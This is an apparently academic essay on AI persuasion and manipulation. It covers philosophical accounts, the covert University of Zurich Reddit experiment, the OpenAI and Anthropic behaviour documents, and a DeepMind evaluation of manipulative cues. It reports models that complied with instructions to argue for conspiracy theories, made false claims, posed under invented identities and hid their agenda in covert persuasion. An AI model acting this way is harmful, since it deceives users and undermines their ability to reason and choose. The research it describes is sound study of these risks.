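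In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to language models. They argue that the models can't be concerned with truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that looks as if it could be true or false. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent.

We can infer little about how often a model is accurate from its lack of concern for truth, since a thermometer also lacks that concern and can still be accurate. The four leading models that Costello and colleagues told to argue for conspiracy theories differed greatly in how many false claims they made. Differences in how their developers trained them are a more likely explanation than differences in how much the models cared about truth.

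Some deployers fit Frankfurt's description of the bullshitter better than models do, because a deployer who keeps whichever arguments change the most minds is indifferent to the truth. Users who take the chatbot for a sincere adviser are also mistaken about the deployer's aims.

Having no stake can be an advantage. As McKenna notes, people often deceive each other because they have something to gain. A model gains nothing from Martin's opinion of NASA, so it has no motive of its own to mislead him. But its deployer may have one, and can use the model to mislead him.

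The deployer may also face less resistance from a model than from human staff. If a campaign told fifty canvassers to repeat a false claim, some would probably refuse, and one might tell a reporter. When told to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused, but the other three models usually complied. So a persuader's stake in the truth can restrain whoever gives the orders, and developers have to build that restraint into a model deliberately.

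### Does respect have to go both ways?

A person who argues can also lose the argument. If Ruth gives the farmer a good enough reason, he may change his mind, or at least admit he has no answer. Agnes, the vegan mother who wouldn't listen to her daughter's objections, seems to have left that possibility out of the conversation.

Work by the philosopher Sarah Buss suggests why this could matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss pointed out in 2005 that manipulation generally leaves people to decide for themselves, because the manipulator relies on them to choose. On the default view, this is the feature that makes argument respectful. Buss also denied that an autonomous person would always object to manipulation, since people often use a fair amount of it to win someone's love. She concluded that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with the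 value of autonomy.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve what they have chosen to pursue. But if Buss is right, argument must be more respectful than manipulation for some reason other than that it leaves people a choice. Reciprocity is a plausible reason. In a respectful argument, each person tries to persuade the other with reasons and is willing to be persuaded in return.

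In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day language models can't take part in cooperative conversation. Cooperative speakers take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation and act accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. People who receive this respect ought to return it, because accepting it without returning it is free riding. So if a language model had discursive respect for people, they would owe it the same respect. But people don't owe language models this respect, so the models can't have it for them.

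Anyone who suspects that people owe something to language models will reject a step in this argument. Its conclusion is also less damaging than it sounds, because a model, like a library book, can lack respect for Martin without treating him with disrespect. Almotahari suggests that people may learn from models as they do from a reliable clock.

But unlike a clock, a chatbot replies, so Martin may reasonably expect it to take his objections into account. It can't fully do so if its instructions fix the conclusion. Gulf Times' *The threat of persuasive AI*, an opinion piece from 2024, doubts that a persuasive chatbot could itself be persuaded. A user might get it to concede a point, but this would be momentary agreement, not a change of belief. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that language models could argue coherently and often sway people, but couldn't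 show that they understood the deeper structure of the dialogue.

A model can also fail by yielding too easily. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studies how people's and models' positions change together over a conversation, and describes patterns including convergence and "over-alignment". If Martin can get a chatbot to agree that the flag looks suspicious just by insisting, its agreement doesn't depend on his reasons.

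*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a better way to disagree. Receptive speakers show that they have considered and understood the other person's view. They acknowledge it, hedge their own claims and emphasise points of agreement, but they needn't concede anything. A model can easily write like this even if its conclusion is fixed. Government Executive (2023) observes that people may think it fair to be open towards someone who is open towards them. Like the canvassers in Marshall's example, a chatbot instructed to defend one conclusion would take unfair advantage of this if it told Martin that it was keeping an open mind.

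Researchers could test for real openness by giving a model a sound objection in some conversations and a confident but unsound one in others. If only the sound objection changed the model's argument, the model would be responding to reasons, whether or not it had any attitude towards the person who gave them.

If the deployer is the persuader, though, the deployer should be open to reasons as well. A canvasser who hears the same good objection on ten doorsteps will probably mention it to her campaign. A chatbot could hear that objection from 10,000 people, concede it every time, and begin the next conversation with the claim it had just given up. A deployer could avoid this by collecting objections and changing the model's instructions in response to the good ones. What Martin said could then change what the chatbot told other people, even though he might never meet anyone from the company.

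### Persuasive power and control over arguments

McKenna also compares language models with the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who sold skill in argument and have a reputation, perhaps an unfair one, for making clever cases for any conclusion. People have always been able to hire someone to argue for them, but McKenna worries about how many arguers a company can now create.

Nobody can think of every argument on a subject by themselves, so people rely on conversations, newspapers, universities and think tanks to supply them. McKenna calls the result the "marketplace of arguments". Ideally, it would offer a representative sample of the arguments on each side. But a model can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes, while people need time to think of them and get them published. Only a few companies have the resources to build the leading models, and those companies could crowd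 out everyone else and largely determine which arguments people come across. McKenna considers this the most important reason to worry about persuasive AI, and it applies even if the companies mean well.

Floridi puts more weight on persuasive power, and in a 2024 paper used the word "hypersuasion" for the relentless influence of AI systems that tailor their writing to each person. McKenna takes Floridi to mean that AI will be much more persuasive than people, and finds this alarmist, because people are vigilant and their minds are hard for anyone to change. The two views overlap, since Floridi also stresses how cheap and widely available this influence will be. But they suggest different priorities. If power is the main danger, making models less persuasive would help, whereas if control is, even a mediocre persuader could do harm by reaching everyone.

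A rough calculation supports McKenna's view. Suppose a canvasser has 20 conversations a day for 30 days and moves each person's opinion by 9.7 points, as the coached debaters did in the 2026 contests. An equally persuasive model that talked to a million people would have over 1,600 times the total effect. Making it as persuasive as the unrestricted AI, at about 13 points, would increase that effect by only a third. The hard part would be getting a million people to spend a quarter of an hour on the subject. Companies whose assistants people already use have a large advantage in doing that.

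Those contests also show that AI has become more persuasive than McKenna assumed. McKenna took it to be roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts, which was a fair reading of the research at the time. In one experiment, messages by the early model GPT-3 about policies such as carbon taxes worked about as well as messages by people. By 2026, AI was beating world-champion debaters in live written conversations, so Floridi was closer to the truth on this point.

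The details fit McKenna's view better. The AI seems to have won by writing more, although McKenna meant the quantity of arguments in public debate, not in a single conversation. Tailoring, which is central to Floridi's account, made little difference in the large British experiments, and most of the effect of the 2026 conversations later faded. McKenna's conclusion also does not depend on AI being only as good as people at persuasion. If it is worrying for a few companies to control a vast number of ordinary persuaders, it is more worrying when those persuaders are excellent.

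The claim that only a few companies can take part is less secure. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a model that runs on a laptop can be trained to persuade well. A local pressure group could probably afford one, and opponents of the bypass could then answer each of its supporters' arguments. They would still have to find people willing to talk to their chatbot, while a popular assistant already has an audience.

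Concentration also makes honest mistakes more serious. If a thousand doctors advise their patients about diet, some will be too keen on fat and others on carbohydrates, and patients who compare the advice may realise that the question is open. If all the patients consult the same model, they will all get the same mistake and may take it for a consensus. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries that people who rely on AI to make complex decisions will let whoever controls it shape their choices, and proposes decentralised truth-seeking as an alternative.

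### Rules that people will dispute

The remaining argument in *Sophistry on steroids?* is political. Suppose everyone agreed that deployers may use AI to persuade people only if their conclusions are true, their arguments are sound, their intentions are good and the audience also hears the other side. People would still disagree about whether a particular deployer had met these conditions.

In McKenna's example, health officials want more than 95% of people to take a new vaccine and use a chatbot to persuade the hesitant. Someone who trusts the vaccine will probably think the chatbot meets the conditions. Someone who thinks the vaccine's risks outweigh its benefits will not, and may campaign against both. The conditions would then have created a new dispute without settling the old one. McKenna finds this argument, like the one about control, more convincing than the arguments about rationality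 and understanding.

This is a good reason not to expect too much of rules, but they can still be useful. Courts and regulators are useful even though people disagree about whether trials are fair and whether advertisements are misleading. Some conditions are also easier to check than others. The officials and their critics may never agree on whether the vaccine is worth taking, but they could agree on who runs the chatbot, what its instructions are, and whether it tells people about known side effects.

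The officials would have a practical reason to be open about these things. McKenna argues in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* that science communicators who hide uncertainties can make distrust worse, because many sceptics already suspect that scientists say whatever serves their interests. If the chatbot left out a side effect and a user found out, sceptics could use the omission to persuade others that their suspicion was right.

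## Is arguing with people for their own good a permitted form of encouragement?

McKenna's health officials want people to take a vaccine partly for those people's own good. Mill would let the officials use that reason to argue for the vaccine but not to compel anyone to take it. Some later liberals are perfectionists, who think institutions may promote some ways of living because they are better than others. These liberals also think institutions have a duty to help people live well, which would give the officials a reason to argue as well as permission. If they are right, argument looks like an ideal method, since it seems to leave everyone free to disagree.

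### Raz's argument

Joseph Raz gave the best-known liberal version of perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The first four steps below summarise Raz's argument, and the last two extend it to AI:

1. Autonomy is valuable when people spend it on worthwhile options.
2. Institutions may therefore promote worthwhile options.
3. Coercion and manipulation invade autonomy.
4. Institutions must therefore promote worthwhile options by other means.
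5. Arguing with people is neither coercion nor manipulation.
6. Institutions may therefore argue with people in favour of worthwhile options, and may use language models to do it.

Suppose a man spends every evening choosing between slot machines. Raz would say that his freedom to choose adds no value to his life while he uses it this way. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers this too strong. It may matter that the gambler runs his own life, even if he runs it badly. That would be a reason not to ban slot machines, but a weaker reason not to argue with him, since he would still make the decision.

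The second step rests on a duty that Billingham (2017) describes in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*. For Raz, people owe one another the conditions for an autonomous life, including enough good options to choose from. The government carries out this duty for them, for example by paying for parks or protecting cultural heritage.

The third step limits how it may do so. Raz writes that coercion and manipulation both "subject the will of one person to that of another". In the abstract of *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of the book, he reconciles perfectionism with the harm principle by giving up coercion. According to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009), Raz thinks the law should discourage even victimless wrongs, but only by gentler means.

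Raz's examples mostly concern which options exist, as when a council builds a swimming pool and gives residents something new to choose. A chatbot that recommends swimming doesn't add an option, but people can't choose one they haven't heard of or have badly misunderstood, so the chatbot can help by using arguments to inform them. This defence works well for a chatbot that explains a vaccine, but less well for one that argues with Martin about Apollo, because believing in the Moon landings isn't a way of life. The chatbot's deployer would need to add that knowing the truth is itself part of living well, or that false beliefs of this kind lead to worse choices elsewhere.

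The earlier findings weaken the fifth step most. Language models have argued people into conspiracy theories about as effectively as out of them, and Ruth's campaigner misled her using only true statements. So an institution can't show that it hasn't manipulated anyone just by pointing out that it used arguments. The move to the sixth step also needs more support. Claire's father neither coerced nor manipulated her, but on Tsai's view he still treated her like a child. The fifth step needs to be narrower, covering only arguments that meet certain conditions.

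### Quong's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Quong rejects the second step. Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, describes Quong as denying, in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), both that liberalism must rest on a particular ideal of a worthwhile life and that a liberal state may promote some ways of life because of their inherent value. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Quong said that liberal institutions should instead provide a fair framework in which people pursue their own plans.

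One of Quong's objections is that promoting the good is paternalistic even without force. As Billingham explains it, Quong counts an act as paternalistic when someone tries to improve another person's life because of a negative judgement about that person's ability to do so himself. For example, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a conference paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise. Her offer is paternalistic in this sense because she doubts his willpower, even though she threatens nothing.

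Quong thinks a state does something similar when it subsidises worthwhile activities. If people already have a fair share of money, they could pay for the theatre themselves, so a government that subsidises tickets apparently thinks they would spend the money badly. Quong objects that this treats citizens as if they couldn't form and pursue their own idea of a good life. The judgement may be true of some of them, but Quong thinks the policy still lowers their moral status, even when its benefits justify it overall.

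The objection is weaker against argument than against subsidies. Cheap tickets can fill a theatre without changing anybody's opinion of the play, but an argument for going works only if people find some merit in the argument. Cholbi thinks that sincerely offering someone reasons usually deflects a charge of paternalism, because it shows at least minimal confidence in the other person's reasoning. But Cholbi adds that people sometimes use reasons only because they are convenient. A health department that would have been willing to trick people, but has a chatbot argue with them because that is cheaper, doesn't show them much respect by arguing.

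Whether Quong's objection applies then depends largely on what the department thinks of the people it wants to persuade. The department can think they haven't seen the latest trial results without doubting their abilities. But if it thinks they will misread the results unless a chatbot leads them to the right conclusion, the objection applies, even if the chatbot sends them exactly the same text.

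Perfectionists have two replies. The first is that governments sometimes promote worthwhile things because markets undersupply them. Billingham takes an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, in which a government pays for a free festival to create a sense of fellowship among citizens. Charging for entry would undermine this, because people would then meet as customers. The government can fund the festival without assuming that citizens make bad choices.

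Once someone publishes reliable health information, such as a clear account of a vaccine's risks, everyone can use it, so a private publisher may struggle to recover the cost. This is a good reason for a government to provide the information and for a chatbot to explain it, but a weaker reason for the chatbot to press people towards one conclusion.

The second reply accepts that some perfectionist policies are paternalistic but denies that this makes them wrong. Chris Mills, whom Billingham discusses, bases the objection to paternalism on respect for autonomy, so paternalism that protects autonomy may be unobjectionable. Helping the gambler stop before he loses his house might be an example. Quong answers that many reasonable people don't give autonomy such an important place in a good life. Billingham points out that this objection matters only to someone who already agrees with Quong that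 the state must avoid controversial ideals.

Neither side is likely to convince the other on that point, but they don't need to settle it for every subject. Almost everyone wants to avoid tetanus, whatever their idea of a good life, so a government can argue for the vaccine without favoring one ideal over another. It would be favoring one if its chatbot argued that people should marry or spend less time at church.

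### Does a company have the same permission?

Quong also doubts that perfectionist policies are legitimate. A law imposes duties on people, and officials may force them to comply, so showing that people would be better off obeying isn't enough to justify it. Quong thinks a state gets its authority by helping people fulfil duties they already owe one another. Raz's defenders can accept this and argue that people already owe one another the conditions of autonomy.

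An AI company can't easily make the same reply, since citizens haven't chosen it to carry out their duties. But it may not need to, because an argument doesn't oblige anyone to agree, and charities, churches and newspapers argue with the public without an electoral mandate. A company may do the same, but it can't claim the special reason that Raz gives the state, and it isn't accountable to voters as the state is. Even a government's mandate doesn't entitle the governing party to use the health service's chatbot to campaign for re-election.

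Billingham contrasts a government that subsidises something with a shopkeeper who cuts her prices. Both change what people are likely to buy, but the shopkeeper isn't being paternalistic, because she is acting for her own good, not her customers'. A company whose chatbot recommends the company's products can avoid Quong's objection in the same way, but then it can't claim to be encouraging people for their own good.

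A company will often have both motives. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income for their covert experiment partly because AI developers have an interest in it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI. A developer might believe a basic income would improve people's lives and also hope it would make them less hostile to AI. A user whose chatbot praised the policy couldn't tell which motive was behind it.

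Users can leave a company they distrust more easily than they can leave a government. But the risk of losing users deters a company only from influence that users notice. Participants who had the open conversation about basic income rated the chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than people who had chatted about autumn did. Eight weeks of covert argument raised bias ratings by only 0.12 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chatbot. If users leave companies that seem biased, a company that argues openly may lose more of them than one that argues covertly.

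### When the user asks, and when nobody does

The easiest case is a user who asks a chatbot to challenge his belief, as Martin might about the Moon landings. The deployer may privately think it knows better than Martin. Cholbi argues that the reply still isn't paternalistic if Martin's consent is minimally rational, because he used his own judgement in giving it. The deployer doesn't need Raz's argument to justify replying, though Cholbi notes that a reply Martin consented to may still be wrong for other reasons, such as deception or manipulation.

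Raising a matter the user hasn't asked about is harder to justify. Suppose the gambler asks for help with a household budget and lists £300 a month for online betting. The chatbot would give poor advice if it didn't mention the betting. But if he asks for a soup recipe and the chatbot brings up the odds on slot machines, it is serving its deployer's aim and not his.

Velez and colleagues designed their covert chatbot to avoid forced mentions of basic income. A second model checked whether each mention seemed natural or forced. If a forced mention came in the last paragraph of a reply, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. This would have made the chatbot less annoying, but it also removed passages that might have shown people it had an agenda. Unlike ordinary users, the participants at least knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

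A well-meaning deployer could do the reverse by having its chatbot say that the user hasn't asked about this, state the point in one sentence, and drop it unless he wants to hear more. The user could then refuse the argument before hearing it. Mill would probably have allowed this and much more.

### A health authority argues for vaccination

Suppose a health authority runs a clearly labelled chatbot that argues for vaccination. For some vaccines, the authority doesn't need a perfectionist justification. Measles spreads from person to person, so the authority can argue for the measles vaccine to protect babies who are too young to have it. Tetanus doesn't spread that way, so the authority recommends that vaccine mainly for the user's own good. Lichtenberg (2016) suggests in *For Your Own Good* that people should distinguish paternalistic from non-paternalistic reasons, because the same policy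 often has both.

Lichtenberg discusses Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's view that rational persuasion is the ideal way for governments to influence citizens, because only rational persuasion fully respects people's authority over their own choices. The government would have to present the evidence fairly, but Lichtenberg doubts that anyone can do this neutrally, because every speaker has to leave some things out and put the rest in some order.

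The legal scholar William Simon once defended a housekeeper, Mrs Jones, whom the police had charged with leaving the scene of a minor accident. She had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon wanted her to choose for herself, so he explained the deal's advantages and then its disadvantages, ending with the remark that it wouldn't be "total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then gave her the same considerations, but he put the disadvantages of a trial last and described the small risk of jail in slightly more detail, and she took the deal.

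A vaccination chatbot has the same problem. It has to mention side effects before or after the benefits, and either order may influence people. Fairness may not require equal time for both sides, either. In another of Lichtenberg's examples, researchers showed Ethiopian villagers documentaries about people nearby who had escaped poverty through planning and hard work. The films had small positive effects on saving and school enrolment six months later. Lichtenberg thinks it would be peculiar to require the researchers to also show depressing films about people who had tried and failed.

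These examples count strongly against requiring neutrality, but the authority can still be fair in a weaker sense. Breakey's account of rational manipulation suggests a usable test, which is whether the chatbot withholds anything it knows the user might consider important evidence against its conclusion. The chatbot can put the benefits first and treat a sore arm as less important than a rare allergic reaction, but it can't omit the allergic reaction to keep people from overreacting.

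Deployers would have to check what their chatbots write, because the same instruction may produce a balanced case on one subject and a one-sided case on another. Velez and colleagues gave the covert chatbot equivalent instructions to argue for or against basic income, depending on the user. The chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before arguing against it, but often mentioned no trade-offs when arguing for it.

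### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Someone who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta". The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in a summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

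The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, language models were given only the post. In the second, another model read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics to help the models tailor the reply. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model picked one by comparing them in a knockout tournament, and the researchers posted it from one of their accounts.

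Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, replies based only on the post 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. These figures are uncertain because the researchers replied to 1,061 posts but left out those no longer on the forum, which reduced the sample to 478. A delta also shows only that someone reported a change of mind that day, and nobody checked whether it lasted. Even if the rates are inaccurate, profiling gained the researchers almost nothing, since the replies written without it did about as well.

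The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that Reddit later let the moderators release. (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total posted at 1,783.) Of the released comments, 43% included a claim to some identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65% included an appeal to personal experience.

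Many of these claims were more ordinary than the ones that made the news. In one comment, a supposed tech worker claimed to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. A reader could reasonably give that experience some weight, but it was made up, so it didn't count as a reason under Mitchell and Douglas's definition.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide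 a service, so researchers must inform them of even low risks.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They said they had reviewed every comment for harm, that the subject was important enough to justify the study, and that disclosure would have made it unfeasible. Their summary says the university's ethics committee approved the study. But *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, published by 404 Media, reports the university's statement that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. 404 Media also found that the researchers had falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

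The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it initially said that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. They said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

### Which conditions do the work?

The researchers also defended the experiment by saying that it took place where "people ask for arguments against views they hold". This is their best point, because every poster on the forum had invited disagreement. If invitation were enough, they would have wronged nobody by arguing. The four cases suggest five conditions instead:

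1. **Invitation.** The listener has asked for the argument or agreed to hear it.
2. **Disclosure of aim.** He knows who is trying to persuade him, and of what.
3. **Fair selection of evidence.** The persuader invents nothing and holds back nothing that he might count as important.
4. **A checkable pace.** He has time to check the claims that matter before he has to decide.
5. **Easy exit.** He can stop whenever he likes, at no cost, and the persuader won't start again.

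The Zurich accounts met the last two conditions. Half of their comments were under about 226 words, and a poster could spend a week considering one or ignore it. The accounts failed on disclosure because posters didn't know that a research team was trying to persuade them, and on evidence because some of it was made up. The posters had also invited other members to argue with them under rules that banned undisclosed AI, so it is doubtful that the invitation covered these accounts.

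Invitation is the condition people are most likely to dispute. Mill didn't require it, and a health authority that waited for people to ask would miss many of those who most need the information. It seems reasonable to require an invitation for personal decisions, like whether to have a child, but not for public facts or urgent dangers, such as when a stranger is about to eat a poisonous mushroom.

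Researchers have a special reason to object to disclosing their aim, because people who know it may respond differently. In the contests between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, but the participants had consented to take part in a study. In the experiments where an AI argued people into conspiracy theories, participants knew they were talking to an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) adds that the consent form included a warning that information in the study might be inaccurate. People can agree in advance not to know everything, as they do at a magic show, but the posters on ChangeMyView had no such choice.

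After the experiment, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research said that people deserve to know how and when scientists, companies or private individuals have systematically influenced them. Telling them afterwards partly respects this, but it comes too late for them to discount what they read. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure isn't enough, because it doesn't show how a system makes itself seem credible. A clearly labelled chatbot can still exaggerate its evidence, so they recommend independent audits. In many of the AI's comments, they also found cues linked to common errors of reasoning, such as vivid cases used in place of statistics. But they didn't measure how often human replies contain the same cues, so it isn't clear that the AI used them more than people did.

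Martin can reread the chatbot's 37 claims whenever he likes, so one might object that it needn't make them at a checkable pace. But pace can still matter if, as Cholbi suggests following Tsai, giving someone a flood of reasons while subtly hurrying them makes the reasons hard to weigh. The deadline may therefore matter more than the number of claims. Martin can take a year to decide about Apollo, but a patient whose appointment is in ten minutes can't check 37 claims about a vaccine. A chatbot talking to her should make fewer claims or offer to move the appointment.

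Few people would dispute that users should be able to leave the conversation easily, but this protects only those who know that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. Easy exit would matter more if the health authority made people argue with its chatbot before they could decline an appointment. That would make refusing harder, and the authority would be moving from persuasion towards coercion.

All five conditions protect the individual listener, but the Zurich experiment may also have harmed the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. A poster who liked the argument he received is still worse off if he now suspects every reply. The moderators could have spoken for the members on this. They had worked with researchers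 before, and one of them told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help, especially when researchers ask first.

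## How do AI companies and the law separate persuasion from manipulation?

A deployer that ignores those five conditions may wrong its users without breaking any rule, but some rules already apply to persuasive chatbots. AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. In the European Union, the AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation.

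### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, left little room for debunking. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, OpenAI wanted the model to give the scientific view and then accept that the user could believe what they liked.

By February 2025, OpenAI had changed its emphasis. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it asks models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the rules barred models from steering people by selective emphasis or omission, and from posing as neutral while pushing an agenda. A user who asked about taxation should get the pros and cons without a built-in stance. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz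 also lists a rule that developers and users couldn't override, which barred models from facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Helping people understand a question often changes their minds about it, so this value still allows a good deal of persuasion through argument.

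OpenAI draws the line where a model starts deciding for the user. It warns, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can tell him so and help him reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

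Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the rules on agendas and omissions probably remain in some form. OpenAI's "red lines" haven't changed. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. It doesn't define manipulation there, which matters because philosophers disagree so much about what manipulation is.

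The protection a user gets also depends on who runs the chatbot. OpenAI calls the companies that build products on its models developers. Their instructions outrank users' instructions but not OpenAI's fixed rules. Much of OpenAI's Model Spec, however, consists of defaults that developers can override. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on human agency as a set of defaults, so a developer could presumably switch it off.

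OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That expectation is reasonable for a chatbot that refuses to discuss football, but less reasonable for one with a hidden slant, because users won't leave over something they haven't noticed. OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

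The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always behave that way. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, cites OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the spec.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's equivalent document relies on principles and rules of action. The constitution is still fairly specific about persuasion.

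Anthropic allows Claude to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may also appeal to people's emotions or self-interest, but only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. For example, it could tell a smoker that his daughter is frightened for him if she has said so and he is discussing with Claude whether to quit. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. Anthropic also gives a test that resembles the hidden-influence account of manipulation. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

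Under Anthropic's honesty standard, Claude shouldn't state falsehoods or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. This rules out what Daphne told Charles about the shop. The standard applies to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it argues one side in a persuasive essay or debate that a user requested.

On contested questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people with very different views. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer its opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude can decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape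 of the Earth, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly even if the user won't like it.

Martin would therefore get a direct answer about the Moon landings, and Ruth would get both sides of the argument about the bypass. Companies that build products on Claude can change its default of presenting both sides, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with threats or false urgency.

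Claude doesn't always behave this way either. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon after publishing the constitution, nearly always complied when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for conspiracy theories, and it often made false claims. It may have treated the instruction as a request for a performance, but the people it was talking to hadn't asked for that and didn't know it was happening.

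### Measuring manipulation

To tell whether its model follows rules like these, a company needs a way to measure manipulation. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed one and tried it on the company's Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, in contrast to rational persuasion.

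Rational persuasion, as they define it, has transparent goals and respects the other person's autonomy. It offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves room for reflection. It succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. This definition is stricter than Mitchell and Douglas's, which doesn't require the persuader to reveal the goal. Manipulation bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

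Akbulut and colleagues also separate attempts at manipulation from success. They hold that an attempt harms people even if it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. They call this process harm. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and the resulting change is bad for the person. To estimate process harm, they counted how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues:

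- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

As a stand-in for outcome harm, they measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

Researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had secret instructions to favour one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

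Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion. Those who had discussed a policy could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had asked the model for such cues, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. Both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. This fits the earlier evidence that language models persuade mainly by giving people information. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, though maligning others was associated with more. These associations don't establish causation, and the researchers didn't correct for testing many of them.

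Manipulation did seem to help in some studies. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards in the finance studies, and better at reversing them in the health studies. Overall, the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where its advantage over the cards was inconsistent. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a company that tested its model only on British voters would learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

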